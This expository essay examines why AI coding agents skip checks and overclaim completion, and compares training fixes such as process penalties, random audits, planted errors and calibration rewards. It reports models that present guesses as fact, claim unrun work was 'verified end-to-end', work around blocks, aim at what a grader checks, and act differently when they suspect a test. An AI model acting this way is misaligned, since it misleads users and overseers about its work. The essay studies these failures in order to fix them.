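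In one of the two, a user asked for a label in the Claude app showing which language was selected for dictation. Opus 4.8 added the label to the main chat but not to the screens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because it assumed those screens had no language setting. When it reported the work as done, it said Claude Code lacked the label and offered to add it as a design choice, but did not say that its reason for leaving it out was a guess. When the user asked why it had skipped Claude Code, the model looked at the code and found within a few turns that dictation there did use a language setting.

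Reading the code would have taken very little effort, and a wrong guess meant an incomplete feature and an interruption for the user. By the one-check rule, the check was worth running unless the guess was almost certainly right. But the new code compiled, and a grader that tested only the main chat would have given it full marks.

### What Anthropic counted in 886 sessions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes counts. Anthropic had Claude screen 886 day-to-day sessions with a nearly final version of the model. Claude looked for problems that were unambiguous and seemed fixable, or that a competent employee would not have caused. Anthropic then grouped similar problems.

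| Problem | Sessions out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details | 3 | 0.3% |

If the sessions were independent, the 95% ranges for the first two rows would be about 3.4% to 6.2% and 1.1% to 2.9%. Errors by the screening model could matter more than sampling error. Anthropic's engineers also may not use the agent the way its customers do.

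In the first row's example, a user launched a change to a live service and asked Mythos 5 to monitor it. After six minutes the model reported no sign of errors, and about an hour later it still found no reason to reverse the change. It had searched for only one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. Searching for other error names would have taken seconds. The model first estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests were affected, and later raised that to around a million.

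In the example for the second row, Mythos 5 rebuilt a revenue-reporting workflow and told the user it had "verified end-to-end". It had run several checks that examine a program without executing it, but it had not run the workflow itself, as it was supposed to. The user ran the workflow straight away, and it failed.

These counts don't measure how often the model skips checks. Suppose the screening caught unverified guesses only when they were wrong, and one guess in ten is wrong. Then 41 flagged sessions would imply about 410 sessions with such a guess, nearly half the sample, and in most of them skipping the check did no harm. If half the guesses are wrong, the figure is only 82. Skipping checks could be sensible for low-stakes work when one guess in ten is wrong, but probably not when half are.

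Overclaiming also occurred in a session that Anthropic hadn't selected for being bad. Anthropic describes four sessions meant to represent typical use, chosen because a grading model had scored their value near the median. In one, Mythos 5 presented a code change as "verified by tonight's run" although it had edited the code since that run. It ran the final version only after the user pushed it to.

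### Overselling in public coding sessions

The research organization Transluce looked for the same problem in 8,600 real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. It counted an agent as overselling if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better verified than the transcript supported. A case was severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as an untested change going live. Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict to remove false alarms.

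Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The match with Anthropic's 1.8% is probably a coincidence, because Transluce's figure leaves out milder cases and includes sessions in which the agent ran a test, saw it fail and reported success anyway. Different models worked on different kinds of task, so the data can't show which model oversells most.

Transluce's researchers saw agents that could easily have done more to verify their claims, but they chose not to measure laziness because it was hard to prove that an agent had neglected something. A reviewer has to show that the check was available, that the agent had not verified the same thing another way, and that the result might have mattered. A transcript seldom contains enough of the codebase to show this.

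Rates also depend heavily on whether they are measured per completion or per session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, monitoring of internal use found a seriously misleading account of how the model had reached an answer. A completion is a single response, and a long session can contain hundreds. If every session had 200 completions and the cases were spread evenly, a rate just under 0.01% per completion would affect nearly 2% of sessions.

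### Perfect scores on short tests

Anthropic also tests diligence directly. For Opus 4.8 it used four tests:

- In the "lazy investigation" test, the model reads a small codebase that is misleading by design. For example, a function may silently cap a value that another function passes to it. The model has to work out the value the program will actually use, which means tracing it through several files. Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer 25% of the time and Opus 4.8 never did.
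- In the summary test, the model receives the transcript of a coding session that went partly wrong, perhaps with failing tests or a missing feature, and a request to summarize the work. Some versions of the request begin by praising the work. Mythos Preview failed to mention the important problems 27.6% of the time and Opus 4.8 failed 3.7% of the time. Anthropic calls this a fivefold fall, but the figures differ by a factor of more than seven.
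- In the flawed-data test, some measurements are broken and the existing code handles them badly, for instance by counting them as zero. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to report the false totals.
- In the overconfidence test, a user quotes a teammate's slightly wrong command for an unfamiliar tool. Opus 4.8 nearly always used the tools provided to check the command before confirming it.

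Anthropic warns that these tests are relatively simple and too short to predict behavior in the long sessions where such failures are most likely. The dictation example supports this warning, because Opus 4.8 made an assumption about what some code did, the mistake it never made in the lazy-investigation test.

Length may not be the only reason for the gap. Every codebase in that test contains a trap, so checking is nearly always worthwhile. The test therefore can't show whether agents drop checks where errors are rare, as theory predicts. A better test would hide one trap among several hundred ordinary codebases and count how often the model still traced the value.

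Results for later models are mixed. Digital Applied (2026), a summary of the Fable 5 card, reports a misleading-summary rate of 4.6% for that model. This is slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but far better than the older Sonnet 4.6, at 65.2%. Opus 5 got a perfect score on a test that is also called "lazy investigation" but measures something else. In this test, the model has to avoid shutting down a healthy computer, so a model that is reluctant to act can score well without investigating. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 outscored Mythos 5 on it for this reason.

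Anthropic also runs automated audits, in which one model tests another in simulated scenarios and a third scores the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Opus 5 was already better than its predecessors at disclosing its own bad or lazy behavior. Yet people who piloted Opus 5 before its release complained that it made overconfident claims, which it often withdrew later. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the Opus 5 card, and the review concluded that the draft understated internal measurements of this pattern. Anthropic revised the card, but its account of the pilot gives no figure for these claims.

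Models that suspect a test may also be more careful than usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge using readouts of the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior. If it makes models check more, the tests overstate how much they check in deployment.

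### Could the agents have done better?

Limited ability is the simplest explanation for a missed check, and it probably accounts for many failures by older models. Anthropic argues that it explains recent models' failures less well, because these models increasingly notice a problem and fail to mention it. In the flawed-data test, the most common failure was to recognize that the code's logic was questionable and report the numbers anyway.

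The field examples support the same conclusion. Opus 4.8 found its mistake about dictation in a few turns once somebody asked. It showed a similar pattern when it had to make a small language model train faster. Its average speed-up was 33-fold, compared with 51-fold for Opus 4.7, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. It typically made one round of follow-up improvements, judged the result good enough and stopped. Anthropic concludes that the model has the ability but doesn't use it consistently.

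In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi describes the model's tagged failures as mostly "lying, lazy and shortcutting or dropping the ball". That seems a fair description of the behavior, but laziness doesn't explain what causes it. A model may also skip a check it could run because it can't tell that the check is needed. Tang and colleagues found that capable planning models asked about irrelevant facts almost as often as relevant ones, which is a different limit on ability from being unable to run a check.

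### Long sessions, human habits and instructions

Some skipped checks look like forgetting. One user asked Opus 4.8 to watch a set of code changes until they passed their tests. The model repeatedly reported that it was watching, and after the user corrected it, it wrote itself a note on how to monitor them properly. At turn 2,740 it admitted that its monitoring had lapsed when the conversation moved to another subject. In a three-day session, it ran a scan solely to produce a billing record, reported that the scan had succeeded, and never looked at the record.

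Long contexts can't explain every case, though. Opus 4.8 made its wrong assumption about dictation at turn 44, and Mythos 5 made its "end-to-end" claim at turn 36. Turn counts are an imperfect measure of context length, because one turn can include reading several large files.

Imitation may also explain why agents skip checks. Language models first learn to predict text, much of it written by people, who often report a conclusion without recording how they checked it. A model may therefore write that a change is verified because reports of finished work usually end that way. During training, Opus 5 was given a cube-folding puzzle and reasoned privately that the usual answer to such puzzles was B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges. This explanation resembles a textbook solution, but the model had not done the analysis it described.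 Outcome reward could produce the same behavior, since a correct guess receives the same reward as a worked solution.

User instructions explain some skips. Opus 4.8 said it made its decision about dictation partly to keep the change within the scope of the original request. But instructions don't explain why Mythos 5 skipped the revenue workflow, which it was supposed to run. Settings also matter, and the same model can evidently check both too much and too little. Anthropic's staff found that Opus 5 kept rechecking answers it had already verified, especially at higher effort levels, while outside users complained that it investigated too little.

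### Working for an imagined grader

The most suggestive evidence that the reward is to blame comes from a model's reasoning about graders. Anthropic found that early in its training, Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about how a grader would assess its work, in tasks that never mentioned grading. In the clearest cases, the model was operating ordinary software through its screens. One task was to add a post to a business's scheduling tool. The model considered whether to add the business's signature, listed four things that "the grader probably checks", and found that the signature wasn't among them. In another task, a user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model considered whether the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, rather than asking the user about the problem.

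Anthropic found this worrying because it implied that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. An agent that works only on what it expects a grader to look at has no reason to check anything else. However, Anthropic saw no clear instances of such explicit reasoning in the final model, which made fewer misleading claims about success than its predecessors.

The reasoning may also continue without appearing in the text. Anthropic examined an early version of Opus 5 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In an expense audit where two rules would count the same receipt twice, the model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At that point the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care". The final answer included the double-counted total but didn't mention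 the overlap. The translations may be inaccurate, and Anthropic ran the tool on transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, so this example doesn't show how often this happens.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's awareness of graders grew during training and was lower in deployment settings. We would expect this growth if rewards taught the model to be aware of graders. The lower level in deployment suggests that this awareness may have less effect on real work.

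Anthropic reviewed about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training and found that the model sometimes submitted programs without compiling or running them. In one case it wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" and submitted its answer. If the program was right, an outcome reward would have reinforced the shortcut. But Anthropic also found that the model often added tests nobody had asked for, which is hard to reconcile with steady pressure to save effort.

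A pass-or-fail reward also doesn't explain the overclaiming. It might teach an agent to skip checks, but it doesn't depend on what the agent reports, so it gives the agent no reason to lie. The false claims must have another cause, such as imitation or a grader that reads the agent's report and gives higher scores to impressive ones. Outcome rewards don't inevitably produce careless agents either, since diligence scores have improved considerably from model to model. But Anthropic also trains its models to follow a written constitution, so the improvement could have come despite the outcome rewards.

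Outcome rewards therefore remain a plausible cause of some skipping in deployed agents, but field data can't show how much of it they cause, because the Claude models in these studies differ in data, size, rewards and tasks all at once.

### The comparison that would settle it

A developer could separate the possible causes of skipped checks by training several copies of one model, taken just before reinforcement learning, on the same kinds of task for the same number of steps. Across the copies, the developer would vary how often unchecked work is wrong and how much a check reduces the reward. For another group of copies, the developer would shuffle the rewards among the attempts, so that training changed the model without favoring success.

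All the copies would then continue the same half-finished sessions from points where a check is available. The sessions would range from short to very long, and some would include an instruction to verify. Whenever a copy skipped the check, the researchers would run it themselves. This would show how often the skipped checks would have found an error, a figure the field studies lack.

| Cause | Result that would support it |
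|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Copies trained with rare errors and a penalty for checking check less than the others |
| Limited ability | Copies that are equally good at the tasks check equally often, and skip mainly where the need for a check is hard to see |
| Long contexts | Every copy checks less in long sessions |
| Imitation | The model skips just as often before reinforcement learning, and shuffled rewards make no difference |
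| User instructions | Every copy checks much more when asked to |

More than one of these could be true. Rewards might weaken the checking habit just enough that it disappears in long sessions, and the copies would then differ only in those sessions. The effects may also be small. Researchers would need about 2,200 sessions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful skips from 5% to 7% of sessions. They would also need several training runs per group, since a single run can lose a habit by chance.

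A cheaper study would run saved versions of the model from an existing training run through the same sessions. If later versions checked less, something in the training would be responsible, but the study couldn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the choice of tasks. Outside researchers could run the full comparison on an open model whose developer has also released the weights from before reinforcement learning.

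## Do penalties, process rewards and random audits keep agents checking?

A developer can try to change how often an agent checks its work without knowing why it skips checks. The developer can reward or penalize the agent's intermediate steps, compare rollouts that differ only in whether the agent checked, inspect a sample of rollouts, or make errors more common in training. It is hard to make the agent check more where checks are worthwhile without making it check everywhere.

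### A bonus for every check

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for failing a task, a test catches 90% of errors, and the developer deducts 0.01 each time the agent runs the test. Testing then raises the average reward only if more than about 1.1% of the work is wrong. If the developer adds a bonus of 0.02 per test, the agent gains at least 0.01 from every test, even on work that is never wrong, so it will test changes to log messages as readily as changes to database settings.

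If every test earns the bonus, the agent can also raise its reward by running needless tests. Fifty of them would earn 0.5 points, half the reward for a success. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favor longer rollouts, and that even a one-time bonus can change which rollout scores best.

A bonus also encourages empty checks. Suppose an empty test loses only 0.001 because it runs faster. The real and empty tests both earn the bonus, so its size doesn't affect the choice between them. The real test is better for the agent only if the errors it catches are worth more than the extra 0.009 it loses, which requires an error rate above 1%. In nearly all the cases where the agent would have skipped the test, it will now run an empty one.

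*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar problem with a reward for repeatedly fixing and retesting code. An agent can get this reward from the judge model by running the same test command several times. The remedy is a program that looks for repeated or pointless commands and scores each step −1 or 0, so it can penalize the agent but never reward it. *WEFT* (2026) removes positive credit from steps that repeat without progress, even when the attempt succeeds. These safeguards should catch crude repetition, but probably not a test that replaces the database with a mock.

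Yi and Song (2026) prove in *HarnessMDP* that a bonus for checking can make a worse policy optimal. They also compared compulsory checks with checks chosen by a learned controller, a program that directs an unchanged language model to gather information, draft, check, revise or submit. The controller learned only from the quality of final results, and the original version almost never checked.

| Task | Episodes with a check, learned controller | Change in score, learned controller | Change in score, compulsory check |
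|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 17.2% | +18.2 | +0.1 |
| Database questions | 16.7% | +13.2 | −0.5 |
| Coding | 17.8% | +10.0 | 0.0 |
| Planning | 6.7% | +2.6 | −2.3 |
| Knowledge work | 5.6% | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Research | 13.9% | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Long memory | 10.0% | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Multiple tools | 8.9% | −1.3 | +0.3 |

Compulsory checks achieved almost nothing, which is good evidence against rewarding checks indiscriminately. The learned controller's gains are weaker evidence for selective checking. In retail, it checked in only 17.2% of episodes, which could have added at most 17.2 points even if every check had raised a score from 0 to 100. The actual gain was larger, so the controller must have improved something else too. The coding score also gave some credit for testing and checking themselves.

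### Shaping the reward

Reward shaping adds rewards during a task to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of addition that never changes which policy is best. The developer gives each state a potential, Φ, which is a rough score for how promising it is. Each step then earns

added reward = *γ* × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

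where *γ* is the discount factor, taken as 1 below. Suppose the state "edited and tested" has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has 0. An agent that runs the test gains 0.5 immediately and loses it when the task ends, so the additions sum to zero, as they do for an agent that skips the test. If 0.5% of edits are wrong, the test prevents an average loss of 0.0045 and still loses 0.01, so skipping remains better by 0.0055. No potential can change that.

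The final state must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. If the developer leaves that potential at 0.5 after a test, the shaping becomes an ordinary bonus.

Shaping can help an agent learn a worthwhile check faster, because the 0.5 arrives right after the test. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep an estimate of each action's value, shaping works like starting with different estimates. But shaping does nothing under GRPO if the developer adds it to the total reward, because the additions sum to the same amount for every rollout with the same starting point, and subtracting the group's mean removes them. Shaping matters only if the method gives credit to separate steps.

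Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. That favors shaping when the reward already reflects what users care about. But a developer whose grader treats a hospital and a photo page alike wants to change which policy is best, which shaping can't do.

### Penalizing the path

Li and Shi do change the reward, using a method called RLVP that adds a score for conduct to the outcome reward. A program examines each action and penalizes breaches of a rule, such as overwriting a file the agent hasn't read. It also gives credit for meeting a pending requirement, such as reading the file first. The penalty or credit applies to that action instead of the whole rollout. Training normalizes the outcome and conduct scores separately before combining them.

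The credit is a kind of bonus for checking, but it is harder to exploit because the agent earns it only by meeting a requirement. Separate normalization also makes GRPO's distortion useful to the developer. When every rollout in a group succeeds, they can be compared only on conduct, so rollouts that skipped a required check score below average even if the penalty is small.

Li and Shi tested RLVP on simulated system administration and customer service tasks. The rules included verifying a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With RLVP, almost every episode was free of violations, and success stayed high. This held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

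A harder test used TerminalBench, in which an agent runs real shell commands. RLVP penalized destructive commands, and violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The agent succeeded on 9.7% of tasks, compared with 12.2% for outcome training, a difference well within the variation between runs. Li and Shi acknowledge that the agent succeeded too rarely to establish whether a capable agent would get the same benefit.

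Rewarding an agent's conduct can increase checking without improving results. In a bug-fixing experiment by Li and Shi, an 8-billion-parameter agent earned credit for running tests and editing code. By the end of training it averaged 7.6 tests per episode in one run and 12.9 in another, several times as many as under outcome training, but it still fixed essentially none of the bugs. Li and Shi say that the model was too weak for the task, and that some of the increase was inevitable because they had rewarded running tests.

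Other experiments show how the method can fail:

- Penalties alone can teach an agent to do nothing. In theorem proving, an agent penalized for errors, with no other reward, ended with a success rate near zero in all three runs. Attempting nothing is the easiest way to avoid errors.
- The wrong rules can have the same effect even with an outcome reward. In airline customer service, generic rules about confirming before acting led the agent to stop taking risky actions. Rules drawn from the airline's own policies avoided this, but the agent did no better than with outcome training.
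- Credit can't reinforce a check that the agent never tries. In one task, an agent had to read an access file and request permission, or its edits would silently fail. Every method that relied on rewards alone scored zero, but adding a single demonstration led to perfect success.
- A model can be a poor substitute for a program that enforces the rules. When the agent's own model judged violations, 94% of its accusations were right, yet training left 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for the program. Success was 0% against 33%. The 33% looks like one run out of three that always succeeded, so this comparison is weak.

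RLVP seems best suited to checks that are nearly always worth running, such as confirming the target before deleting a database, because its penalties don't depend on how likely an error is in a particular case. A rule requiring the full test suite after every edit would be as wasteful as a bonus for checking. People also have to write the rules, and Li and Shi leave finding them automatically as an open problem.

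### Comparing rollouts with and without a check

A developer can measure how much each check helps instead of deciding in advance which checks are good. One way is to run the task from the same point with and without the check, and credit the check with the difference in success. This could avoid the need to judge each step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) says such judgments are rarely possible for agents. For example, nobody can tell whether a search was useful before seeing what it returns.

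*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge model to pick out a part of a rollout that may have mattered, then runs new continuations from just before and just after that part and compares their success rates. The judge only selects the part to test, so it can't give credit to an impressive but useless step. *TACO* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after a tool call. The call gets positive credit only if it changes a wrong answer to a right one, and negative credit if it does the reverse.

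These comparisons are still noisy when errors are rare. If 2% of edits contain an error and a test catches 90% of errors, running the test adds nothing to the reward on 98.2% of edits and adds 1 on the rest. The average gain of 0.018 is correct, but the developer needs comparisons on about 220 edits before that average is twice its standard error. Running more continuations from one edit doesn't help, because they all share that edit's error or lack of one.

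Measurements can also understate the value of a check that the agent usually runs anyway. If the agent runs the test in 90% of the continuations that start before the test, the measured difference shrinks to a tenth of its true size. The developer has to block the test in one branch to measure the difference accurately.

Each comparison also requires a copy of the agent's environment. *WEFT* compares several attempts at each part of a task by restoring the same state before each attempt, which is practical for simulated tools but not for a phone call to a bank.

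When targeted credit improves results, the targeting may not be the reason. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) studied tasks in which five to eight tool calls must all succeed but the grader scores only the last. How many steps received credit mattered more than which ones. The paper recommends a control that gives credit to the same number of randomly chosen steps.

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a fixed model to score each step and makes the credits within each kind of action sum to zero. If checks are one kind of action, a useful check gains credit and a useless one loses it, but checking as a whole gains none. This should discourage empty checks, but it can't restore a habit of checking that the outcome reward is removing.

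### Random audits of rollouts

A program can easily see whether an agent ran a test, but a person or a strong model may have to read the test to see whether it was empty. That takes effort, so a developer may inspect only a random sample of rollouts and penalize any that lack a required check. This deters skipping if

audit probability × penalty > cost of the check

If checking lowers the agent's reward by 0.01 points and the developer audits 5% of rollouts, the penalty must exceed 0.2 points to deter skipping. If auditors detect only 80% of skipped checks and wrongly accuse 10% of the agents that did check, skipping raises an audited agent's chance of a penalty by only 70 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed about 0.29 points.

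This calculation assumes that training responds to average rewards, but GRPO doesn't when it divides by the spread of rewards in a group. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, four with the check and four without. The developer audits 5% of rollouts and deducts 0.3 for each skipped check it catches, which should be enough to favor checking on average. But in 81% of groups, the audits miss all four skippers, and each checker gets an advantage of −1. When the audits catch one skipper, each checker gets only +0.33.

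Averaged over all groups, the checkers' advantage is about −0.75, so training teaches the agent to skip checking. Even an enormous penalty would raise the average only to −0.74. To make training favor checking, the developer would have to audit about 25% of rollouts or stop dividing by the spread. Without that division, the average update correctly favors checking.

### Checks during a task and verification afterwards

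Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two ways of spending resources on information. Wang uses "audit" to mean a check that the agent chooses to run during a task, which reveals a hidden fact and can change what the agent does next. A verifier reveals the true outcome after the task, so it can improve only later attempts. For a coding agent, a unit test before deployment is an audit, and a slow end-to-end test afterwards is a verifier.

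One experiment tested how much verification a model needs during training. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved arithmetic problems, each with a classmate's suggested answer that was right only 30% of the time. The training score, or proxy, gave equal weight to a model's estimate of whether the answer was correct and to whether it copied the classmate's. Trained on the proxy alone, the model copied the suggestion 99.7% of the time, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32%.

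Wang then verified a random 5% of answers. The simplest way to use the results is to replace the proxy with the true outcome on verified answers. A better way makes each verified answer stand for the 95% that nobody verified:

reward = proxy + (1 / 0.05) × (true outcome − proxy) if verified, and otherwise the proxy

The example below uses illustrative proxy scores.

| Answer | Proxy | True outcome | Average reward, simple replacement | Average reward, weighted correction |
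|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, copied from the classmate | 0.90 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Right, worked out independently | 0.45 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 |

Simple replacement still favors copying, and in the experiment it left accuracy at 32%. Verifying 20% of answers raised accuracy only to 45%. With the weighted correction, verifying 5% of answers gave final accuracy between 96.5% and 98.2%, depending on the version, compared with 98.2% when Wang verified every answer. A version that did not use the proxy and gave unverified answers no reward reached 97.5% but learned more slowly.

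This result is encouraging for random audits, but the conditions were favorable. The training method compares each answer with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the spread, so the correction kept its proper size. Errors were also common. If only 2% of answers were wrong, verifying 5% of answers would catch about one wrong answer per 1,000 answers. Training would count that answer twenty times, making updates noisy.

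Other experiments used tasks in which the right action depends on several hidden facts, each suggested by an early clue. The outcome shows only whether the combination was right, so it reveals little about any single clue. In a task with four facts, learning from outcomes took about 21,000 attempts, compared with about 600 when the learner could see the facts during training. If each fact costs a tenth as much as a verified outcome, learning from outcomes is 87 times as expensive as learning with the facts visible.

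Seeing the hidden facts in training sometimes also led agents to check more afterwards. In one simulated task, a check raised the best achievable success rate from 68% to 80% and deducted 0.05, so checking was worthwhile. A small neural network trained with the hidden facts made an average of 0.71 checks per episode, while networks trained in other ways checked in at most 9% of episodes. But when Wang gave language models a similar choice, none checked in the final test, although by the paper's formula the benefit of a check would have slightly exceeded the deduction.

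### Graders that look for themselves

An outcome reward can't encourage a check for errors that the grader never sees. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a grader to inspect the computer after an agent had finished. A judge model reads the agent's actions and recent screenshots, lists what must be true for success, and either gives a verdict or sends a second model to look for missing evidence. For example, if a task requires notes on every slide, one slide without notes is enough to fail it.

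The grader has its own decision about when to check, and its rewards set the terms:

| Verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If *s* is the chance of a correct verdict from the screenshots alone, stopping earns 1.7*s* − 0.7 on average. Inspecting earns *t* − 0.3 on average, where *t* is the chance of a correct verdict after an inspection. A judge that is always right after inspecting should inspect whenever *s* is below about 82%. But because a wrong verdict loses less after an inspection, even an inspection that doesn't improve accuracy earns more than stopping when *s* is below 57%.

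The trained judge doesn't seem to have exploited this much. In 33 cases where the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence, it directed 62% of its inspection steps at relevant evidence, compared with 48% when GPT-5.4 chose what to inspect. Across three benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter judge reached the correct verdict 74.1% of the time. GPT-5.4 with examples scored 68.7%, and the same 4-billion-parameter model without this training scored 69.6%.

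Wang and colleagues then used the trained judge to train another agent. The share of 280 tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. When the untrained judge supplied the rewards, the share was 45.7%, only four tasks fewer.

Most of its remaining errors are also of the more dangerous kind, approvals of failed work. During this training, 18.6% of its verdicts were wrong, but it rejected at most 4.6% of successful attempts, so at least 13% of its verdicts must have been false approvals. Egashira and colleagues found that such approvals can do lasting harm if they follow a pattern the agent can learn.

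Wang and colleagues could inspect each finished desktop only once, because inspecting it could change its state and rerunning the agent might not reproduce that state. This problem also makes both better graders and matched rollouts harder to use.

### Planting errors

If natural errors are too rare to keep an agent checking, a developer can add some. Airports do something similar because people tend to miss rare targets. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that insert prerecorded images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage. Many countries require these systems, partly because they also identify screeners who miss too much.

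*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. Planted threats make targets more common, so they should make screeners search more thoroughly. They should also lead screeners to stop more innocent passengers, because people demand less evidence when targets are common. At an airport, an alarm typically leads to a manual search and a test for explosives, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*.

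The planted threats are hard to make realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample of the inserted images, and 24% had visible flaws. An agent might similarly learn to recognize planted bugs by their style and check only when it sees one.

Even realistic planted errors teach the agent that errors are more common than they naturally are. Suppose 0.1% of tasks contain a natural error, a missed error lowers the reward by 1, a test catches 90% of errors, and training deducts 0.01 for running it. The test prevents an average loss of only 0.0009, so training will tend to teach the agent to skip it. If the developer plants errors in 5% of tasks, the error rate rises to about 5.1%, the test prevents an average loss of 0.046, and the agent learns to run it.

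But the agent has now learned to expect errors 51 times as often as they occur in use. If the test also rejects 5% of correct work, 49% of the work it rejects in training contains errors, compared with 2% in use. The agent may rewrite correct work because it trusts the test's rejections too much.

Reweighting corrects this on the same principle as Wang's formula. Training multiplies each update by how common that kind of task is in real use, divided by how common it is in training. Here, updates from tasks with a planted error get about a fiftieth of their original weight, and updates from other tasks get slightly more than theirs. The developer should apply the weight to the update instead of the reward. Every rollout in a group faces the same planted error, so their rewards would all be multiplied by the same weight, and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards would cancel it.

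After reweighting, the test again gains 0.0009 and loses 0.01, so an agent that learns correctly will drop it. Planting errors and reweighting solves the scarcity of evidence but doesn't correct a reward with the wrong stakes. If the planted errors resemble natural ones and the developer knows the natural error rate, about 75 unchecked rollouts are enough to establish the benefit of a perfect check with no penalty, compared with about 4,000 without planted errors.

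A developer could instead leave the weights out deliberately. The one-check rule multiplies the error rate by the stakes, so making errors 51 times as common encourages checking about as much as making each failure 51 times as bad. That could compensate for a grader that understates the harm, but the factor is the same for a hospital and a photo page unless the developer plants more errors in tasks where failure matters more.

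## Can rewards for calibrated confidence keep checking in proportion to risk?

Developers who penalize skipped checks or plant errors have to decide where checking matters. They could instead have the agent estimate how likely its work is to be right, and reward accurate estimates. An agent that learns to recognize when it might be wrong could then check more in those cases. Whether it does depends on how much a check increases its reward, which varies greatly between reward formulas.

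### Rewarding an honest probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. The rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Squared error, also called the Brier score, is proper. If an edit is right with probability *p* and the agent states *q*, the average penalty is

*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

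The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because an agent that is 98% sure does best under it by saying 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined squared error with the usual outcome reward:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

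An agent that states its true probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so it still gains by being right more often. Damani and colleagues prove that this reward favors both choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability truthfully.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model rewarded for both correctness and calibrated confidence was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded for correctness alone. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37. It was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right answer higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance,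 for the other model.

On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the average gap was 21 points, compared with 46 points for training on correctness alone. A 21-point gap is still far too large for judging whether an edit has a 2% or a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

### The price each formula puts on an error

Suppose 2% of an agent's edits are wrong, and a perfect check lets it fix every error. Under a plain outcome reward, the check raises the average reward from 0.98 to 1, a gain of 0.02. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the check raises the average from about 0.96 (0.98²) to 1, a gain of about 0.04.

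Half of that gain comes from fixing errors, and half comes from the agent being able to state 100% confidence instead of 98%. A check would raise the reward by about 0.02 even if the agent couldn't fix any errors it found. Under the one-check rule, a check has no value if it can't change the agent's next action. Here it can still change the stated probability, and rewarding that change makes sense if somebody will use the probability.

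A logarithmic penalty makes the check worth more. The agent loses −ln(*q*) when it is right and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong, so an agent that says 98% and is wrong loses 3.9 points. The average reward without a check is 0.88, and a perfect check is worth about 0.12.

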